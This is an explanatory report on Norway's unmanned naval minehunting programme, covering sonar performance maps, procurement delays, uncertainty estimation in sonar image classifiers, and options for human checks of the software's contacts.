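Sonar can cover an area without revealing every mine in it. A half-metre mine may stand out on smooth mud but disappear among boulders of the same size. MCM Insite uses the sonar data to estimate how visible mines would be on a given seabed. FFI first wrote it for analysis after a mission, then built it into the vehicle's autonomy system once SAS processing could run in real time.

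The software considers two things, which Sæbø calls image quality and image complexity. Image quality is about how well a mine would show up in a given patch of the image, and it depends on coherence and on how straight the vehicle's track was. Image complexity is about how hard it would be to tell a mine from its surroundings. It combines two measures:

- **Anisotropy** is the degree to which the pattern on the seabed runs in one direction. Sand ripples, for example, produce parallel bright and dark bands.
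- **Multi-scale variance** is how much the brightness of the image varies when measured over areas of different sizes. Scattered rocks produce strong variation, including at the scale of a mine.

MCM Insite looks up these values in a table that gives the expected minehunting performance. FFI derived the table from a large collection of sonar data for which it knew the real performance. There is more than one table, because performance also depends on the type of mine and on how the data will be analysed. A large cylinder is easier to find than a small stealth mine, and a person and an ATR program may miss different objects. MCM Insite then maps the expected performance across the search area.

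If performance is below a preset threshold when the survey ends, the vehicle runs a new set of tracks at right angles to the first. A mine hidden in the shadow of a rock may be visible from the new direction, and ripples look different when the sound travels along them instead of across them.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how that might work on an area that is half flat mud and half rock. Both halves have a coherence of 0.9, so the images are equally clean. Anisotropy and variance are both low on the mud, but at least one of them is high on the rock. The table gives a 95% chance of finding a mine on the mud and 60% on the rock, an average of 77.5%. This is below the threshold of 80%, so the vehicle makes a second set of tracks.

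If the two views were independent, the chance of missing a mine on the rock both times would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the chance of finding it would rise from 60% to 84%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a mine wedged between boulders may be hard to see from either direction.

Relying on an average can also leave part of an area poorly searched. If only a tenth of the area in the example were rocky, the average after the first survey would be 91.5%, well above the threshold. The vehicle would stop, even though it would still have a 40% chance of missing each mine on the rock. The map would show this weak spot, so an operator should check it before declaring an area searched.

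Closer tracks can help when coherence is low and the images are noisy at long range, but they won't reduce the clutter in a boulder field. Treating image quality and complexity separately therefore helps in deciding what to do next and estimating what the vehicle may have missed.

FFI tested performance evaluation during a mission in 2018. Sæbø reports that the vehicle could adapt its tracks and repeat a survey by itself, but doesn't compare the predicted performance with the share of mines found. That comparison matters because the table comes from past data, so the estimate could be wrong for an unfamiliar type of seabed or a mine that isn't in the table, even if every measurement is accurate.

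### The planned force

The Navy's concept replaces specialised minehunters with a crewed support vessel and equipment that can move between ships. Teams could also operate the equipment from land. In 2019 Hauge and Fardal described the following parts, while the Navy was still comparing several alternatives:

| Equipment | Task | Included in |
|---|---|---|
| Large AUV (the existing HUGINs) | Same tasks as the medium AUV, with longer range and endurance | All alternatives |
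| Medium AUV | Mapping, detection, classification and identification | Some alternatives |
| Small AUV | Work in water up to 10 m deep, with more limited performance | All alternatives |
| Remotely operated vehicle or single-use weapon | Identification and disposal | All alternatives |
| Acoustic, electromagnetic and mechanical sweeps | Minesweeping | All alternatives |
| Mine clearance divers | Shallow or hard-to-reach places | All alternatives |

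Kongsberg's *Maritime Mine Counter Measures* describes unmanned surface vessels (USVs) that carry AUVs, disposal systems and sweeping gear into the minefield and launch them there. The support vessel can then stay farther away, and the AUV doesn't use its battery to reach the search area. But the USV must launch and recover the AUV at sea with nobody on board, which FFI was still researching in 2023.

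For minesweeping, two USVs would tow a sweep between them that imitates a passing ship to set off the mines. FFI has been working on how two boats can keep formation, plan a route together and follow the rules for avoiding collisions. It also led a proposal to the European Defence Fund for an autonomous heavy minesweeping system, with 18 partners from 11 countries, according to a notice in TED, the EU's procurement journal (2026).

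People would remain more closely involved in disposal. A USV would carry a single-use weapon to the area and stay connected to it by an optical cable, while an operator on the support vessel would steer and fire the weapon. FFI expects divers to handle complicated cases. The Armed Forces also seem to plan to keep using divers, since *Prosjektoversikt FAF 2026-2033*, a list of planned defence investments, includes new equipment for the mine clearance divers.

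Hauge and Fardal also pointed out that the Navy needed a common command system and new operating procedures to make full use of the vehicles. The vehicles would have to handle classified information to work at their best, but the presentation described Norway's Security Act as poorly suited to unmanned systems. A vehicle could therefore perform well in FFI's trials and still need further approval before the Navy could use it as intended.

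### Delays and ageing ships

In 2019 the Navy expected the first parts in 2023 and a complete working system in 2026 or 2027. Sæbø's slides that year gave 2026 for initial capability and 2028 for full capability. By November 2020 the Ministry of Defence had chosen three modular systems, two for ships and one for use from land. But the next phase, which would define exactly what to buy, was already late because of new investment rules and extra work on the concept, according to ministry slides published by the industry association FSI (2020). In May 2023 Andersen was still giving Sæbø's dates of 2026 and 2028.

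The 2026 date no longer fits the procurement schedule. In its March 2026 proposal, the government planned to sign the contract that year and receive deliveries from 2028. It is unclear whether the agency had signed by early December. Even if it had, the Navy looks unlikely to meet its goal of full capability in 2028, because the first new equipment would arrive that year and crews would then have to learn to use it. The Navy already has its HUGINs, so the delay affects the complete system more than the Navy's ability to search with AUVs.

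The ships meant to carry the equipment will arrive even later. Norway plans to buy up to 28 standardised vessels, built largely to civilian standards, to replace more than ten existing classes. FW MAG's *The Kongsberg and Salt team has been selected* lists a planned 18 medium and 10 large vessels, with mission decks that can take modular MCM equipment. The government has warned that the number and pace of deliveries must fit the budget.

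The materiel agency awarded the design contract to Salt Ship Design and Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace (Naval News, *Kongsberg and Salt Ship Design to design Norway’s Standardized Vessels*, 2026). The agency expected a reference design by the end of 2026, a building contract in 2027 and the first ship in 2030 (Naval Technology, 2026). If both schedules hold, the MCM equipment will start arriving two years before the first ship. The Navy would then have to use it from land or other vessels, which is easier with equipment in containers.

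Britain has chosen the same design for the motherships of the Royal Navy's unmanned minehunting systems. Nordic Defence Sector's *UK commits to buying three Norwegian standardised vessels* (18 November 2026) reported that Britain had committed to three ships, with an option for three more, and that the first delivery was expected in 2031. The purchase is part of the agreement under which Norway is buying British Type 26 frigates.

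Meanwhile the Navy is keeping the Oksøy and Alta ships in service. Slides from the defence minister's talk at Sjømilitære Samfund (2024), a Norwegian naval society, list all four among the ships that the standardised vessels will replace. They will be 33 to 38 years old in 2028, against an expected life of 25 years. The 2026 proposal warns that some types of vessel will have to sail longer than planned during the transition, but doesn't name them.

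Recent purchases also suggest that the Navy won't retire these ships soon. The materiel agency has signed a maintenance agreement worth up to NOK 870 million with the shipyard Umoe Mandal, covering both classes and the Navy's Skjold-class corvettes. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway signs new agreement with Umoe Mandal* reports that the agreement includes measures to extend the ships' lives. In spring 2024, the Navy also began using new acoustic sweeps from the Finnish company Patria. They replaced older gear on the Oksøy and Alta ships, according to Altair's *Sjøforsvaret odebrała sprzęt przeciwminowy* (2025), and Patria had completed deliveries by February 2025.

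### Products without a Navy order

Norwegian companies offer other vehicles that could fit the Navy's concept. Kongsberg markets a full range of underwater and surface systems for MCM, including HUGIN Edge, a smaller member of the HUGIN family. HUGIN Edge wasn't part of the 2017 order, and the 2019 plan counted the Navy's existing HUGINs as large AUVs. HUGIN Edge might suit one of the other roles in that plan, but the Navy is not known to have bought any.

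In January 2026 two other companies, Eelume and Maritime Robotics, presented the Eelume WP960, a 9.6 m USV that can also carry a crew. It holds up to eight of Eelume's AUVs, surveys at 4 knots and can travel at more than 30 knots. Another company, Biodrone, is to provide software that recognises mines in the sensor data. Maritime Robotics' *Launching a new unmanned surface vessel for mine countermeasures* (2026) says the vessel fits the Armed Forces' plan for standardised ships and already has its first missions booked, but doesn't name the Navy as a buyer. Eelume's Thomas Nygaard claims the system gives control over "every square centimeter" of any fjord, but the announcement includes no detection results to support this.

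Eelume has a three-year contract with the Ministry of Defence to develop its AUV further and demonstrate that it can work with a range of military platforms, according to Ocean Autonomy's *New defense contract awarded to Eelume*. The announcement mentions no purchase of vehicles for the Navy's minehunting force.

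## Reliability and human verification

The Navy's new vehicles will collect more sonar images than people can study closely, so someone has to decide which of the software's results to trust. A result can be wrong because the image is bad, for example if a navigation error blurred it, or because the classifier mistakes a mine for a rock in a good image. Sometimes the error is in the reference label, the answer that researchers treat as correct when they train and test the software. These errors are hard to notice because a network that repeats them is scored as correct.

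### What a stated probability is worth

A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit with a camera, but a ship may sail over a missed mine because the Navy believes the route is safe. If leaving a mine behind is N times as bad as making a visit, a visit is worthwhile when the contact has more than a 1/N chance of being a mine. For example, if N is 1,000, any contact with more than a 0.1% chance of being a mine should be visited.

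This rule depends on accurate probabilities. If the software gives 1,000 contacts a 0.05% chance each, but 2% are mines, a minehunter who follows the rule will skip them all and leave 20 mines. The software's uncertainty is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90 of every 100 labels with 90% confidence should be correct.

Neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. A typical classifier ends with a softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Those numbers cover only the classes the network knows, so it may give a new type of mine a score of 98% for clutter. In a 2025 thesis on underwater images, Marnet calls this a well-known problem and finds that deep learning research in this field rarely uses uncertainty estimates.

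The training method can also distort the probabilities. Moore and colleagues used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies easily. This helps when clutter far outnumbers targets, but it can leave the classifier poorly calibrated. For one of their measures, they therefore used the threshold that gave the best result instead of 50%. A navy can't choose a threshold this way on a new seabed, because it doesn't yet have the correct labels. HUGIN's software gave two contacts off Elba scores of 99%, but this doesn't show that such labels are right 99% of the time.

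### Running varied versions of one network

In *Classification of Imaging Artifacts in Synthetic Aperture Sonar With Bayesian Deep Learning* (2025), Orescanin, Olson and colleagues from the US Naval Postgraduate School and FFI used FFI's sonar data to test two ways of estimating uncertainty. Their network detected image faults rather than mines. Earlier automatic checks measured the width of small bright reflectors, but speckle can make an image seem sharper than it is, and overly large reflectors can make it seem blurrier.

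The researchers chose 28 HISAS 1032 images from four areas in Norwegian waters and one off Italy. They set three aside for the final test and made faulty versions of the other 25:

- **Sound speed:** they formed the image again with an error of 40 m/s.
- **Yaw:** they added an error of 0.35° to the vehicle's recorded heading.
- **Noise:** they lowered the signal-to-noise ratio to 5 dB, which means about three parts signal to one part noise.

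They then cut the images into patches 6 m square, about 84,000 of them for training. The network had to label each patch as fault-free or as having one of the three faults.

An ordinary network has one fixed value for each parameter and gives the same answer every time it processes the same patch. Monte Carlo dropout switches off some of the network's units at random on each run, during use as well as training. Flipout instead learns an average and a spread for each parameter, then varies the parameters randomly within that spread. The Flipout network has twice as many parameters as the ordinary one and took about twice as long to train.

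In both methods, the software processes a patch several times and averages the probabilities. It then calculates the normalised entropy, −Σ p log p / log 4, where p is the average probability of each of the four classes. The result is 0 if all the probability falls on one class and 1 if the four are equally likely. Suppose half the runs assign all the probability to a yaw error and the other half assign it all to no fault. The average is 50% for each, which gives an entropy of 0.5, whereas any single run would give 0.

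### What the 20% rule would mean for a person

Flipout classified about 93% of the patches correctly, and Monte Carlo dropout about 87%. When the researchers discarded the 20% of patches with the highest entropy, flipout's F1-score rose from 0.92 to 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it equals accuracy because the four classes were the same size. With Monte Carlo dropout, the researchers had to discard nearly 40% of the patches to reach the same score.

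If the uncertain patches went to a person instead, the figures for 1,000 patches would look like this:

| Group | Patches | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Sent to a person | 200 | 64 | 32% |
| Left to the software | 800 | 16 | 2% |

A random selection of 200 patches would contain only about 16 errors, a quarter as many as 200 patches chosen using the uncertainty estimate. Even if a human checker corrected every error in those patches, 16 errors would remain in the unchecked ones.

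The most uncertain patches are the most useful to check. In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty quantification with deep learning through variational inference* (2023), Orescanin, Harrington and colleagues rejected the most uncertain 10% of patches, which raised accuracy by 4% from 92%. If that means 4 percentage points, then among 1,000 patches, the 100 most uncertain would contain about 44 errors and the next 100 about 20.

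Sending a fifth of all patches to a person would still be unworkable in a survey. At HUGIN's mapping rate of about 400 square metres per second, the person would receive about 8,000 patches an hour, or more than two a second. A single alert for each stretch of doubtful images would be more practical.

The researchers also measured the 0.98 on separate parts of the same 25 images that supplied the training patches, and they used those parts to choose between the methods. Their confidence intervals are very narrow, 92.68% to 92.76% for flipout's accuracy, but these cover only the random variation between runs, not how much the accuracy would change in another fjord.

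Orescanin and colleagues use "calibrated" more loosely than usual. They mean that the score rises as they discard uncertain patches, which shows that the network's uncertainty tends to be higher where it makes more errors. A network could meet that standard and still be right only 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 95%. They chose flipout partly because it gave higher probabilities to the correct classes, but that doesn't establish that the probabilities match how often the network is right.

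### The held-out images

The three images set aside for testing give a better idea of performance in a new place. The first showed rock with a channel of mud through it. The network did well on the rock but made more mistakes in the mud, especially with yaw errors, and its uncertainty was usually high where it was wrong.

On the second image, of flat sand with trawl marks, it recognised all three simulated faults but labelled the fault-free version as having a yaw error. Uncertainty was high there too, so a person checking the result might have caught the mistake. Without that check, a vehicle acting on the label might resurvey an area it had already imaged well. Yaw errors are hard to see on smooth seabed because they show up mainly as false copies of strong reflectors, and sand has few strong reflectors.

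The third image was recorded on a day with waves and strong currents, and had real faults. Nobody knew the correct label for each patch, so the researchers couldn't calculate accuracy. The network labelled most of the image as having yaw or sound speed errors, which is plausible given the conditions. Its uncertainty was high in a smooth area where faults are hard to see.

Real images often have several faults at once, but the network could give each image only one label. When the researchers combined faults in the first image, strong noise hid the other faults. The network still recognised a 40 m/s sound speed error easily alongside a small yaw error, with an F1-score of 0.97, but the score fell to 0.65 for a 20 m/s error. The smaller error is closer to the 24 m/s difference that HUGIN encountered in Horten's harbour.

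Training choices also affect reliability. Orescanin, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Effect of Commonly Used Data Augmentation Techniques*, tested which altered copies of the training images help a network find faults. Mirroring the image patches along the track keeps shadows on the far side of objects, and it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.2%. Mirroring them across the track puts shadows on the wrong side, and it lowered accuracy to 81.0%. Zooming in or out by up to 20% raised accuracy to 92.0%, even though it also makes the images physically inconsistent. Zooming might do more harm in mine recognition, where size is one of the main clues.

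### Faster estimates, and the problem of unfamiliar objects

Running a network 25 times on each snippet takes about 25 times as much computing, which is a problem on an AUV with limited power. In February 2024, the University of Tromsø (UiT) and FFI began a project on fast uncertainty estimates for objects in sonar images. UiT's *Transforming ocean surveying by the power of DL and statistical methods* describes near real-time estimates as the main goal. The researchers plan to use sparse networks, which need less computing because they have fewer active connections, and to study how simulated training data affects the estimates.

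The project has no known published results on sonar. As of January 2026, the larger UiT project it belongs to listed three papers, on microfossils, pain in fibromyalgia patients and a statistical method. That list may be incomplete, since it omits *Quantifying uncertainty in foraminifera classification* (Martinsen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the same group. That paper compared networks with four senior geologists on 260 images of microfossils and sediment grains. Averaging over several networks, or over altered copies of each image, helped improve both the classifications and the uncertainty estimates. The geologists' doubts were also a useful sign of where errors would occur. These results make the approach worth trying on sonar, although microfossils under a microscope are much easier to image than mines.

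Faster estimates won't help if the network is confidently wrong about something new. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) cites earlier work in which Monte Carlo dropout and groups of networks gave arbitrarily low uncertainty for data unlike their training data. For SAS images, *Identifying anomalous objects in SAS imagery using uncertainty* (2015) describes a detector that uses high entropy as a sign of a previously unseen object. This works only if the new object produces high entropy, and a mine that closely resembles a boulder may not.

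### When the camera shows nothing

*Challenges of Labelling Unknown Seabed Munition Dumpsites from Acoustic and Optical Surveys* (2022) gives reason to be careful about treating a photograph as the best evidence of what a sonar contact is, as researchers usually do. Researchers from FFI and the universities of Bath and Oslo studied a site in the Skagerrak, about 700 m deep, where British and American forces dumped chemical munitions after the Second World War. HUGIN had surveyed the site with sonar and later photographed part of it.

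Many objects visible in the sonar images were missing from the photographs, and small shells were missing more often than large bombs. The researchers presume that sediment had buried the missing objects, since sound at 100 kHz can penetrate a little way into the seabed. Some objects also nearly disappeared from the sonar images when scanned from another direction.

Because the objects' true classes were not known for certain, the labeller gave each object a ranked list of plausible classes. A longer list meant more doubt, and a list with only one class meant the labeller saw no alternative. One person produced 8,920 labels for 5,331 objects in 35 hours, covering only 0.1 square kilometres of a site that the researchers had chosen for its difficulty.

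Photographs covered 585 of the objects, but only 290 of these could be identified clearly enough to serve as a reference. Even the sonar labels the labeller was most certain of matched the reference only about 60% of the time for specific types, and around 80% for four broad groups (shells, bombs, debris and natural objects). A network trained on such labels would learn the labeller's mistakes, and a test that used them would count some of the network's correct answers as errors. FFI's own mine experiments largely avoid this problem because the researchers knew where the objects lay.

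A photograph of bare seabed doesn't rule out a mine, because the object may be buried or the camera may have missed it. At a height of 6 m, HUGIN's camera covers a strip only about 6 m wide, so a small position error is enough to miss the object. A photograph that clearly shows a rock at the right spot is much better evidence that the contact isn't a mine. If the photograph shows only bare seabed, the contact should stay open until another sonar pass, a sensor that can detect buried objects, or a diver settles it.

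Mines laid recently on firm sand are probably buried less often than munitions that have spent decades in soft sediment, but the wartime mines off Oslo are as old as the Skagerrak munitions.

### What a person can check, and when

On a traditional minehunter, the crew follows each contact through to disposal before moving on. Unmanned vehicles search a whole area first, so people receive the results in batches. The material they can check depends on the stage:

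| Stage | Material | What a person can judge | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Maps of coverage and expected performance | Whether the vehicle searched each part well enough | Mines missed in well-covered parts |
| Classification | Snippets and the surrounding sonar image | Whether an object has the size and shape of a mine | Objects for which the software made no snippet |
| Identification | Photographs | What a visible object is | Buried objects |
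| After disposal | Record of an explosion, new images | Whether the mine is gone | An intact mine, if only the disposal charge exploded |

*Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems* (Midtgaard, Warakagoda and colleagues, 2019) extends performance maps to all these stages. The method divides the map into cells small enough to hold at most one contact and calculates the probability that a mine remains in each. It also covers contacts that the Navy deliberately leaves alone, for example when the Navy needs only one safe route.

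A cell that has been searched may still hold a mine even if the search found nothing. If the chance of a mine was p before the search, and the search detects a mine with probability d, the chance that one remains is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). With invented values of 1% for p and 90% for d, this is about 0.1%. If a ship crosses 50 such cells and the cells are independent, the chance that at least one holds a mine is about 5%.

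In *A Bayesian Network Approach to Evaluating the Effectiveness of Modern Mine Hunting*, Hammond, Midtgaard and Connors added evidence from explosions and later inspections by sonar or camera. In simulations, this improved estimates of how many mines the enemy had laid. A human check after disposal can therefore change the estimated risk for the whole area.

It is unclear who in the Norwegian Navy confirms that a contact is a mine and who authorises its disposal. A map in Sæbø's slides has separate categories for mine-like contacts, ground mines and cleared ground mines, so a person or system must move contacts from one category to the next. The operator who would fire the disposal weapon from the support vessel may need someone else's permission.

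### Every contact or only the uncertain ones

A rule that a person must check "every contact" could mean every object that the software labels as a mine, or every snippet, including those it labels as clutter. Suppose a survey produced as many snippets as FFI's 2023 test, with the same results. At the Skagerrak labeller's pace of 14 seconds each, checking the 1,109 snippets labelled as objects would take a little over four hours, and checking all 21,123 would take 83 hours. Answering yes or no should be quicker than the Skagerrak labelling, which also required drawing boxes, but the ratio would stay the same. The shorter check would miss every mine labelled as clutter, including half the cylinders.

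Checking uncertain snippets as well is a compromise that would recover some of those mines, but nobody has published how many it would recover with FFI's classifier. The 2025 study doesn't provide this number because its network was used to detect image faults.

Some evidence suggests that people and software do better together. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* divided images from mine countermeasures exercises off Belgium between operators and software according to how difficult the seabed was, and concluded that the software can extend and complement human work. *On human perception and automatic target recognition* uses data from a real mine search at sea to compare several divisions of labour that require different amounts of operator effort. Speed is the main advantage in *Deep Mix*, a Finnish study in which software sorted sonar images several times faster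 than a single operator. The study also found that the software would benefit from more data to detect the most difficult targets.

Software can also reduce the number of images people have to look at without judging whether they show mines. Anderson, in *Summarise and Identify Large Imagery Dataset using Latent Representation*, explores grouping similar SAS images so that an operator can view a few examples from each group. This could save a lot of time on monotonous seabed, but if an image of a mine is placed in a large group of boulder images, the operator might never see it.

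A human check is also less useful if the person just accepts the software's answer. The Skagerrak researchers warned that even the size of a box drawn around an object could influence the labeller, because it suggests the type of munition. A label such as "clutter, 99%" would be a much stronger hint. Operators could record their own judgement before seeing the software's, at least for some contacts. This takes longer, but it would show whether they are catching errors or only approving the software's answers.

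It seems clearly right for a person to check every contact before disposal. Few contacts reach that stage, so the checks add little work compared with sending out a weapon, and a mistake could destroy a wreck or a cable. Far more snippets are labelled as clutter, and in a large survey people can probably check only the uncertain ones. The Navy would first need to test the uncertainty estimates on mine types and seabeds that the network hasn't seen.

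Having a person check a random sample of the confident clutter labels would add some protection. If they check 300 and find no mines, the true share of mines is probably below 1%. A sample of this size can reveal a classifier that is failing badly, but it can't show that an area is clear, because 1% of 20,000 snippets would still be 200 mines.

Neither policy helps with a mine that the blob detector never marked. A person would have to look through parts of the full sonar image to find such mines, or the vehicle would have to search again from another direction. The Navy could also lay dummy mines in the search area before a survey and count how many the software marks. That would directly measure how often the software misses mines, though only for mines that resemble the dummies.
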